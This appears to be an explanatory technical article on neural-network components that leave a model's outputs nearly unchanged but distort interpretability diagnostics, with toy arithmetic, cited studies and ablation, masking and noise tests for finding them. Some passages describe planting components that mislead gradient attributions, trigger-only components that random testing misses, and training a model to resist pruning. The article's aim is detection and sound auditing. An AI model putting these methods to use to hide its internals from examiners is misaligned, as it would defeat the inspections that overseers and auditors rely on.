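# Detecting model components that do nothing for outputs but distort internal diagnostics

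## What an inert component is and how it can mislead an inspection

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. No person chooses the weights, and reading them reveals very little, so people who want to know how a network arrives at its outputs take measurements inside it, called diagnostics. They record the values that pass through the network, compute how sensitive the output is to each input or weight, and fit small classifiers to the recorded values.

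An inert component is a part of a network whose removal changes the outputs little or not at all on a stated set of inputs. Ordinary networks contain many of them, and most matter only to engineers who want a smaller model. Some, however, strongly affect an internal diagnostic. An examiner who relies on that diagnostic will describe components that the outputs do not depend on, and may miss the ones that produce them.

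### The parts of a network and the readings people take

The smallest part is a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a value that has just come out of such a function and "unit" for the other individual values; here "unit" covers both.

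Most language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this list. Some of what it adds comes from attention heads, small sub-networks that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the rest comes from blocks of ordinary units. Because these contributions are added, two of them can cancel. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two possible tokens, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Logits of 102 and 101 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters.

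The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. Examiners use it for attribution, which means scoring how much each word or pixel mattered to a prediction. The parameter gradient is the rate at which the output, or the training loss, changes as a weight changes. Training relies on parameter gradients, and engineers also use them to rank weights by importance.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains that people keep probes simple because a powerful probe could succeed through its own learning capacity, whatever the activations contain.

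Auditors treat readings of a model's internals as evidence. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits at rising levels of access, from outputs alone to logits and then hidden layers, added one at a time from the output inward. One task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie, and another was to tell whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to internals mattered more for these two tasks than for estimating a fairness gap, where extra queries and computing power helped more. For detecting lies, the first hidden layer the auditor could see was crucial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to full activations, weights and architecture, and describes outsiders' access to internals as highly limited for now. A component that acts only on internals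 could therefore mislead the audits that gain most from access to them.

### A toy network

Consider a network with one input x, three ReLU units and one output. For x above 0 the real unit computes x, and its output weight is 2. Two extra units each compute 100x, one with output weight +3 and the other with −3. The output is then

2·x + 3·100x − 3·100x = 2x.

At x = 1 the three terms are 2, 300 and −300, which add up to 2, so deleting both extra units doesn't change the output. When x is 0 or less, all three units give zero, so the extra units make no difference there either. A cancelling pair is two units whose large, opposite contributions sum to zero at the output.

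The extra pair doesn't change the input gradient either. As x rises, the three terms change at rates of 2, 300 and −300, so the sum changes at a rate of 2 with or without the pair. But the pair dominates the gradient on the output weights. Raising an output weight slightly raises the output by that amount times the unit's activation, so the gradient on each output weight equals the activation behind it, which is 1 for the real unit and 100 for each extra one. The pair accounts for 200 of the total of 201, or 99.5%. Ranking these weights by gradient would put the two useless ones on top. Taking the gradient of a loss instead of the output would not help, since that multiplies all three numbers by the same factor.

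| Reading at x = 1 | With the pair | Without the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Input gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient on output weights, sizes added up | 201 | 1 |
| Gradient on input weights, sizes added up | 8 | 2 |
| Activations, added up | 201 | 1 |

The two extra units are inert only as a pair. Removing only the unit with weight +3 lowers the output to −298, and removing only the other raises it to 302. An examiner who removes units one at a time would conclude that both are vital.

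The cancellation also breaks as soon as training resumes. Suppose the correct output at x = 1 is 1, and training takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.0001. The weights +3 and −3 both move down by 0.01, to 2.99 and −3.01. The pair now contributes about −2, and the network's output falls from 2 to roughly 0. Without the pair, the same step takes the output from 2 to 1.9995. So the pair contributes nothing to the function the network computes before the step, but it almost entirely determines how the network would respond to further training. The gradient reading reflects that response accurately and misleads only an examiner who takes it as a measure of what the network uses now.

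### Output change and diagnostic change

An examiner can look for such a component with two measurements. One is the component's output change, which is how far the model's predictions move when the examiner removes it. For a model that gives probabilities, Ferrando and colleagues list the KL divergence among the popular measures of this change. With probabilities p before the removal and q after it, the KL divergence is the sum over all options of p·log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are identical. A shift from 73% and 27% to 70% and 30% gives about 0.002, and swapping the two original probabilities gives about 0.46. An average over many inputs can hide a large change on one input, so the maximum is also worth checking.

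The diagnostic change is how much a chosen diagnostic changes under the same removal, so it depends on the diagnostic. In the toy network, the removal leaves the input gradient unchanged but reduces the summed gradient on the output weights from 201 to 1. For a probe, a natural measure is the share of verdicts that flip.

Removing an inert component that distorts a diagnostic changes the output little but the diagnostic a lot. Removing a working component usually changes both, and removing an inert one often changes neither, though this depends on the diagnostic. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that an attention head can attend to several tokens and still output almost nothing, so it looks active to anyone who inspects only its attention pattern.

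Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a related case in a small four-layer transformer. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the readout and skips everything in between, which assumes that whatever the component adds to the residual stream stays there. In this model, six heads in the third layer removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had added. The method still attributed to the first-layer head a direct effect favouring "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard. This attribution stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so it did not depend on the sentence. The attributed direct effect is misleading, but the head need not be inert, since layers in between can use its output before the later heads erase it.

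### Three degrees of inertness

A component is inert only relative to a set of inputs, and the size of that set determines which readings the component can distort and which tests can expose it.

The strictest degree is inertness on every input, as in the toy network. Such a component cannot alter input gradients. If f is the network with the component and g is the network without it, then f and g agree at x and at x + ε. The ratio (f(x + ε) − f(x))/ε is therefore the same for both networks at every ε, and so is its limit as ε shrinks to zero, which is the input gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent when their outputs are equal for all inputs, and they hold that an attribution method should give both networks identical scores. Gradients satisfy this requirement. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance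 propagation do not, because they pass finite differences back through the layers, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences.

The cancellation does not extend to parameter gradients. A weight's gradient measures the effect of changing that weight slightly, and the cancellation no longer holds after such a change. With 3.01 in place of 3, the toy network outputs 3 at x = 1.

Whether a component is inert depends on which output is measured. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged, but adds that function's gradient to the gradient of each logit. A component that does this is inert for the probabilities but not for the logits. An examiner who reads logit gradients therefore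 has to compare the logits before and after removing a component, since equal probabilities don't guarantee equal logits.

Activations can vary even more without changing the output. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with one hidden layer. They call a set of units a zero group if the units' contributions to the output cancel through their output weights. A common diagnostic for such a layer is a similarity matrix, which holds the inner product of the two lists of activations for each pair of inputs. The matrix is a sum with one term per unit and doesn't include the output weights, so a unit counts in full even when its effect on the output cancels. Theiss and colleagues split the sum into an essential part, from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from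 everything else. They show that two networks computing exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

The possible spread grows with the number of spare units until it reaches a limit. For ReLU networks and P test inputs in general position, where P is at most the input dimension plus one, P(P−1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough to make the same function compatible with a correlation arbitrarily close to +1 or −1 with any reference matrix. For ten test inputs, that is 44 extra units. This theorem establishes what can exist but provides little evidence about what training tends to produce. The same work proves that, under certain conditions, the version of a network with the smallest sum of squared weights has no auxiliary part. In the toy network, that sum is 20,023 with the pair and 5 without it.

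A probe takes in the same activations, so its readings can shift too. Lee and Kondor prove a limit on this at the last hidden layer. Suppose two models have last hidden layers of equal width and their logits always agree. If the activations span all the dimensions of that layer and the readout has full rank, meaning that every direction in the layer affects its output, then an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) connects the two sets of activations. Any linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other. An inert direction must therefore be one that the readout ignores, or lie in an earlier layer. The toy network has directions that the readout ignores, because its readout compresses three activations into one number. Even where the theorem applies, the map can stretch some directions enormously, so a similarity score, or a probe carried over without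 refitting, may still change.

If a component is inert on every input, running more inputs will never reveal a change in output. The tests that apply are removing whole groups of units, proving the smaller network equivalent, and inspecting the weights.

A component that is inert only on ordinary inputs meets a weaker condition, and it can also distort the input gradient. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. Taxes are a third input and always equal 0.4 times income. Since 0.4·income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, adding 1000 times this quantity to the score changes no real applicant's score. However, the gradient with respect to gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look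 negligible.

The gradient for income measures the effect of earning more while paying the same tax, which no applicant can do. If income rises by 1 and taxes rise by 0.4, the score rises by 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, as it did in the original model. Images and text leave much more room for such effects because they have far more input dimensions than real data varies along. To test for this kind of component, an examiner can try off-data inputs, such as an applicant with an income of 1 and no taxes, for whom the extra term adds 400 to the score, or measure gradients only along directions in which real data varies.

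The last degree is inertness on all inputs except those containing a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase. Random testing can easily miss the trigger. If one input in a million contains it, a test on 100,000 random inputs misses it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about three million inputs. A deliberately chosen phrase may be far rarer than that. The component may also have zero activation and zero gradient on ordinary inputs, so that it changes neither the outputs nor the diagnostics there. The remaining options are to search for the trigger directly, to look for unexplained structure in the weights, or to prove that the network gives the same outputs with and without the component over a whole region of inputs.

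### Natural and planted cases

Some inert components are planted. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a second network into a text classifier. The classifier kept 99% of its predictions, but its gradients pointed to irrelevant words. Many more inert components arise on their own. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) describes units that are zero, constant or proportional to one another as a generic feature of feed-forward networks. In large language models, a few residual-stream dimensions are naturally so large that they dominate similarity scores.

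Ordinary training also produces partial cancellation, so an examiner who finds two parts of a model working against each other may have found nothing more than that. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer adds a vector that points partly against the one the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In one model whose training history is public, the pattern was missing 5% of the way through training and visible by 21%. The paper interprets this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested that interpretation and found that 40% to 70% of the cancellation would remain if the next layer opposed the previous layer's contribution only as strongly as it opposes a random direction. Much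 of the opposition comes from the activation function, which lets a small negative value through where a ReLU would give zero. Setting those values to zero in one block moved the cosine from −0.18 to −0.03 in one reported case and from −0.22 to +0.03 in the other.

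## Removing a component and measuring what changes

Ablation means removing a component and rerunning the model on the same inputs to measure how both the outputs and the internal diagnostics change. The result depends on how much the examiner removes at once and what they replace it with. Careless choices can make an inert component look vital or a working one look inert.

### The test step by step

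1. Choose the unit of removal. It can be a single unit, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the residual stream. Small pieces locate a component precisely but take more runs. Large pieces can hide it: as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes, one head often mixes unrelated functions, so an inert part can share a head with a working one.
2. Choose the replacement value, usually zero, the component's average or its value on another input.
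3. Choose the inputs and write down what they are, because a finding of inertness holds only for them. Small details count, such as whether each text opens with the special token that marks a beginning.
4. Choose an output measure that compares the altered model with the original model, not with the correct answers. A removal that spoils ten right answers and repairs ten wrong ones leaves accuracy where it was.
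5. Choose the diagnostic, such as a gradient ranking, a similarity score or a probe's verdicts, and record it before the removal.
6. Remove the component and record both changes, as averages and as maxima.
7. Repeat the removal with randomly chosen components of the same kind, number and depth.

If a component only distorts the diagnostic, removing it changes the output no more than removing the random components does, but changes the diagnostic far more. A small output change alone is weak evidence, since ordinary models contain many heads that an examiner can remove without much effect.

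Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, compared the effects of setting a model's few largest activations to zero with those of zeroing the same number of random activations. Their internal diagnostic was local complexity, which counts the units that switch between on and off somewhere in a small neighbourhood of an input. Two of their models were language models, a small one trained on Shakespeare and the open model Pythia 160M.

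| Model | Set to zero | Accuracy | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare model | nothing | 63.48% | 11.65 |
| Shakespeare model | 4 largest activations | 25.98% | 43.09 |
| Shakespeare model | 4 random activations | 63.67% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | nothing | 41.21% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest activations | 21.09% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random activations | 40.55% | 2,518 |

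Zeroing the largest activations changes both accuracy and local complexity, so by this test they contribute to the model's outputs. Zeroing random activations changes neither by much. Zeroing an inert component that distorted local complexity would leave the Shakespeare model's accuracy near 63% but still change the local complexity in the last column.

However, most activations are small, so a random control of this kind shows only that the number of zeroed activations does not explain the result. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control. It searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and kept the 16 that best matched the target set in depth, in how much removing them hurt task performance, and in how much it changed the output. An examiner who suspects that a component is inert cannot match controls on output change, because that is what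 the test is meant to measure, but can match them on activation size.

### What to put in the component's place

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no neutral value for a component's output, so every ablation replaces that output with some other value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because nothing in training makes it a resting state.

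*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the current input that later layers need. It can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows that the model was using the component's information.

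To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least when it replaces a component's output. They tested it on GPT-2 small with prompts that name two people and say that one of them gave something away, leaving the model to name the other. For the median head or block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage under the three common methods therefore came from inserting the wrong value.

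The choice of replacement value matters even more when the examiner keeps a few components and replaces all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components that its method had identified as important. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the others were set to zero, and in 3% when they were given resampled values. When the experiment instead replaced the important components and kept the rest, the results for the three replacement values were within seven points of one another. According to the paper, more predictions survive with zeros because most of what a model writes into the residual stream pushes away from the predicted token, so zeroing the rest also removes that opposition. Zeroing alone is therefore weak evidence that a small sub-network suffices and that everything else is inert.

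Whether a removed component is replaced with zero or with an average matters less for weights than for activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights in a small Gemma model with zeros in one version and with the average of the whole weight matrix in another. That average is close to zero, so the two versions hardly differed. The median gap in KL divergence was 0.008 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 2%.

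### Components that carry a constant

The results of replacing activations with zeros and with their means differ most for massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as activations that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median of their layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, a middle layer holds about 40,000 activations for a short sentence, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

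Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, replaced massive activations in a range of open models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
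|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Setting LLaMA-2-7B's largest activations to zero ruins the model, but setting them to their means leaves it unharmed. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest one averaged 2,556.8 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.0. Later layers need this activation to be close to 2,557, but it carries almost no information about the text because it is nearly the same for every text.

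Some components carry a constant. Suppose the toy network, which computes 2x for positive x, had one more unit with an activation of 50 on every input and an output weight of 1. The network would then compute 2x + 50. Setting the new unit to zero lowers every output by 50, while setting it to its mean changes nothing. An engineer could replace the unit with a fixed 50 added to the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what stays constant. Zeroing alone would make such a unit look vital and mean ablation alone would make it look inert, but running both shows that the model needs the value and that the value holds no information about the input.

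Owen and colleagues did not test resampling. But LLaMA-2-7B's largest activation has a spread of about 5.5%, so replacing it with a value from the same position in another text should have much the same effect as replacing it with the mean. A value from an ordinary position would usually be close to 0.2, so using it should have much the same effect as setting the activation to zero. A report of a resampling test therefore has to state where the replacement values came from.

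Setting similarly large activations to zero in Falcon-2-11B raises perplexity by only 7.5%, so they are close to inert there. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which activations are harmless to remove, only a weak tendency for the damage to be greater where the activations appear and disappear abruptly. Ablation is therefore still needed to determine whether a large activation matters to the model's output.

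*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains what the constant is for. It divides the layers of LLaMA-2-7B into 64 blocks, alternating between attention and ordinary units. Block 4 writes the huge values, which stay in the residual stream because the blocks after it add far smaller amounts. Block 62 writes almost the same values with the opposite sign. The two contributions have cancelled by the end of the network, much like the toy network's extra pair, but the blocks in between take them as input. Before each of those blocks, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its size. When a few huge values dominate a token's vector, this step produces nearly the same vector whatever the token was, and many attention heads attend to that token by default.

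It is less clear whether a model has to work this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 while perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave smaller models a separate, protected channel for the answer. The huge activations reappeared inside that channel, and the paper takes this as evidence that they serve a function. The two findings are consistent if a different design can serve that function in another way. In either case, a redesigned model that works without these activations doesn't show that they are inert in a model that has learned to depend on them.

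Weakening a component slightly and deleting it can have opposite effects on performance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, weakened the influence of these activations in Qwen3-4B by masking some dimensions that feed attention. Scores on five benchmarks each rose by less than one point.

Massive activations also strongly affect common diagnostics such as the entropy of a layer's activations, which is low when most of their squared length lies along one direction. If the first of 100 tokens has a vector of length 100 and the others have length 1, the first contributes 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,099, so at least 99% of the total must lie along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved the general form of this bound and tested it by ablation. When they removed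 the first layer's MLP contribution to the start token in LLaMA3 8B, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads that focused on the start token fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found that gradients also concentrate on the first token, and that normalisation dampens them more strongly where activations are massive.

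Replacing a component's output with zeros can break the model, so the diagnostic then describes a damaged model. Replacing it with its mean keeps the model intact but also keeps the huge constant, so the diagnostic hardly changes. For diagnostics computed from activations, the examiner can avoid both problems by running the model unmodified and leaving the component out only when computing the diagnostic.

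### Cancelling pairs and pruning scores

Setting one unit in the toy network's cancelling pair to zero changes the output at x = 1 from 2 to −298 or 302, depending on the unit, so each unit looks vital. Using the unit's average activation instead of zero doesn't help. If the inputs are 1 and 3, each unit in the pair has an average activation of 200. Replacing the +3 unit's activation with 200 gives 302 at x = 1, where the correct output is 2, and −294 at x = 3, where it is 6.

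Engineers who prune large models rarely test each weight by removing it, because that takes one run per weight. A common shortcut is to multiply each weight by its gradient. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so the size of the product estimates the effect of deletion. In the toy network at x = 1, the real unit's output weight scores 2·1 = 2. The products for the extra units' output weights are 3·100 = 300 and −3·100 = −300, so each scores 300. Pruning the lowest-scoring weights first would delete the real unit and keep the useless pair, leaving a network that outputs zero.

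The estimate is exact here because the output is linear in each output weight, so deleting one extra unit moves the output by 300. But it doesn't measure the effect of deleting two weights together. Keeping the signs would have revealed the cancellation, since 300 and −300 add up to zero. The estimate has a further weakness in deeper networks. Li and Janson point out that a gradient describes only small changes, and a full deletion can have a quite different effect in a strongly nonlinear model.

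Ranking the toy network's units by the size of their output weights also puts the real unit last, because its weight has size 2 and the other two have size 3. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured how much the ranking matters in trained networks. In a transformer with 4,096 hidden units in the pruned layer, removing units in order of the size of their outgoing weights left 258 units just before accuracy fell below 95%. A greedy method, which chose the next unit afresh at every step, left 140. In a version whose outgoing weights were nearly equal in size, ranking by size left 1,120 units and the greedy method left 462, because equal sizes don't indicate which units the computation needs. A greedy method would still fail on the toy network, because its first step would remove the real unit, which gives a loss of 2, instead of either of the other units, which give a loss of 300.

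### Compensation after removal

The opposite error arises when other parts of a model compensate for the removed component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. For each attention layer, they measured the direct effect, which is the amount the layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit when passed straight to the readout. They then replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts and measured the total change in that logit. In most layers the total change was smaller than the direct effect, even though removal might also have been expected to disrupt later layers.

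Two responses partly offset the loss. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally push the predicted token's logit down, pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they offset about 70% of the loss. Results varied widely between replacement prompts, so the researchers averaged over 15.

A small example shows why a backup is hard to find. A primary unit contributes 5 to an output, and a backup contributes 4 minus the primary's contribution, or zero if that is negative. With both units intact, the backup contributes nothing and the output is 5. Removing the primary lowers the output only to 4, because the backup then contributes 4. The primary therefore appears to account for a fifth of the output, although it supplied all of it. Removing only the backup changes nothing. Its activation and gradient are also zero, so measurements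 of the intact model can't distinguish it from a dead unit. Removing both units lowers the output to 0.

Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general, and their main example follows the same pattern. When GPT-2 small has to name the second person, three heads write the correct name. The model's margin for that name over the other is 2.57. Removing the three heads changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

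Part of the compensation occurs without any backup component. Before the readout, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so everything that remains grows. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it lowers the divisor enough to enlarge everything by 2%. The logit gains 0.02·15 = 0.30 from the rescaling and loses 1.02·0.5 = 0.51 with the head, so it falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives this formula and estimates that rescaling may account for 30% of the compensation for single heads.

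The replacement value also affects the rescaling. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Rushing and Nanda also found that compensation varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original contribution. An average over many texts can therefore make a head look inert even though it has large effects in both directions.

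*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts that seem to compensate for a removed component were already opposing it, and that removal only releases this opposition rather than switching on a backup. The researchers gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved those units' activations in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its counterpart, and measured how the contributions of later parts changed. The response was close to a straight line, whereas a backup that switched on only at some threshold would produce a flat response followed by a rise. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of the range. Of 81 downstream parts, 68 responded reliably,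 and 52 of these counteracted the signal.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly supports this account. Removing ten related heads from Pythia 410M one after another gradually reduced other heads' suppression almost to nothing. But cutting only the direct connection from those ten heads to their backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so at least some of the response travels by other routes. Opposition is common in the intact model anyway. Patrawala and colleagues showed it between adjacent layers, and when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

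Ahmad and colleagues' account implies that resampling a unit's activation from another true statement will barely change it, so the unit will look inert. To test whether the unit carries the difference between true and false, the examiner has to resample from a false statement.

If other parts of a model fully compensate for a component's removal, the component meets the definition of inert even though the intact model relies on it. To distinguish it from an unused component, the examiner can remove it again while holding the outputs of all later components at their original values. This prevents the compensation, so any change in the model's output is the component's direct effect. The test takes one more run per component and misses any effect the component has through later layers.

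### Joint removal, learned masks and weight noise

Removing several components together reveals both cancelling pairs and backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. At one second per test, testing every pair would take six days, and testing all 178 million sets of three would take more than five years. When the replacement values come from other inputs, both members of a pair must get theirs from the same input. In the toy network at x = 1, replacing both activations with their values at x = 3 keeps the output at 2, but replacing only one gives 602 or −598.

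Gong and colleagues look for backups without searching through pairs. The examiner names a primary set, measures every other component's effect with and without that set, and looks for effects that grow when the set is removed. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small. The method scored a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. However, the examiner has to know the primary set in advance. With the 16 matched sets in its place, the figure dropped to 40%, which is worse than chance.

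The same method would miss the toy network's cancelling pair. Removing the −3 unit changes the output by the same amount whether or not the +3 unit is present, so its effect doesn't grow. But because the two effects add and cancel, removing one unit lowers the output by 300x and removing the other raises it by 300x, on every positive input x. An examiner can find such pairs by removing each component once, recording the signed effects on many inputs, and jointly testing only the pairs whose effects are equal and opposite. In a real transformer, normalisation and later layers disturb this addition, so the effects won't be exactly opposite and the search will miss some pairs.

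Learned masks search over all combinations of components at once. A mask gives each component a switch, and an optimiser adjusts the switches to keep as few components as possible while the model still performs the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each component kept. At every level of loss tested, this method found much smaller sub-networks than pruning by attribution scores did. The toy network illustrates one possible reason. If switches can take values between 0 and 1, both extra units can fade together, and at half strength the output is still 2 + 150 − 150 = 2. The penalty falls as they fade, and the search never has to pass through the outputs of −298 or 302 that result from removing only one of them.

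Components outside the mask may be inert, but some may be backups. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes a method that guards against this by rewarding poor performance from everything outside the selected sub-network, as well as rewarding the sub-network for being small and reproducing the original behaviour. A backup left outside would let the remainder do the task, so the added reward favours including it in the sub-network.

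Learning a mask takes far more compute than a single ablation. The work on weight-sparse transformers ran 256 optimisations to tune its search, in 32 rounds of eight. It also rescaled the final logits after pruning because the pruned models were poorly calibrated. An examiner who allows such a correction should also report the output change without it. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reduces the compute by discarding low-scoring connections first and learning masks only for the rest. It warns that parts which matter only in cooperation can score low, so a harsh first cut removes them. The result from a mask holds only for the task on which the mask was trained, and a developer can train a model to resist pruning.

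Adding noise to the weights can screen for cancelling pairs with less computation. The examiner changes each weight by a small random percentage and measures how much the output changes. In the toy network, raising the real unit's output weight by 1% raises the output at x = 1 from 2 to 2.02. Raising the +3 weight by 1% instead adds 0.03·100 = 3, which raises the output from 2 to 5. An output that changes by 150% when one weight changes by 1% must be a small difference between large terms. The noise has to be independent for each weight, since raising +3 and −3 by the same percentage leaves them cancelling.

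Noise on either member of the pair is enough, so the examiner can find one member by adding noise to half of the components, then to half of the more sensitive half, and so on. For 1,024 heads, this takes about ten rounds. Testing that head together with each of the others takes another 1,023 runs, far fewer than the roughly half a million needed to test every pair. The noise test cannot detect a component whose activation is zero on the chosen inputs, such as a dormant backup or a component that activates only on a trigger.

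Sensitivity to noise also does not prove that anyone planted a pair, because LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations depend on a close balance too. If block 62 cancelled a value of 2,557 with an error of 1%, about 26 would remain, more than 100 times the median activation. The examiner therefore needs to know how strongly an ordinary model of the same design reacts to the same noise, which cannot be worked out from the toy arithmetic.

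## How much of an ordinary model is inert

Ordinary training leaves many inert components in a model, so finding one is not in itself evidence that somebody planted it. To judge a finding, the examiner has to know how many inert components comparable models contain and how strongly they distort the same diagnostic.

### Inactive attention heads

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* covers 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers scored every attention head by 12 rules. Some rules use attention weights, such as the share of attention that goes to the first token. Others use the length of the head's value vectors (the vectors it can copy from each token) or of its output. Half the rules divide a head's score by the average for its layer. The researchers then zeroed the outputs of heads that looked idle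 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Attention to the first token is the usual sign of an idle head. When heads were ranked by this measure, an average of 4.61% could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other eleven rules for each model raised the average to 12.18%, with a range from 5.76% to 20.60%.

The 12% describes heads that a model can do without on a particular exam question, which is a looser standard than a small output change on every input in a stated set. The researchers chose the heads afresh for every input and picked the best rule for each model after seeing the results, so an engineer could not necessarily delete 12% of the heads for good.

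Measuring output length can identify idle heads that attention weights miss, because a head's output is an average of its value vectors, weighted by attention. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 30. Its output has a length of about 3. Another head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens whose value vectors all have length 0.1, so its output has a length of at most 0.1. Ranking by first-token attention would classify the first head as idle and the second as busy, although the first head's output is at least 29 times as long.

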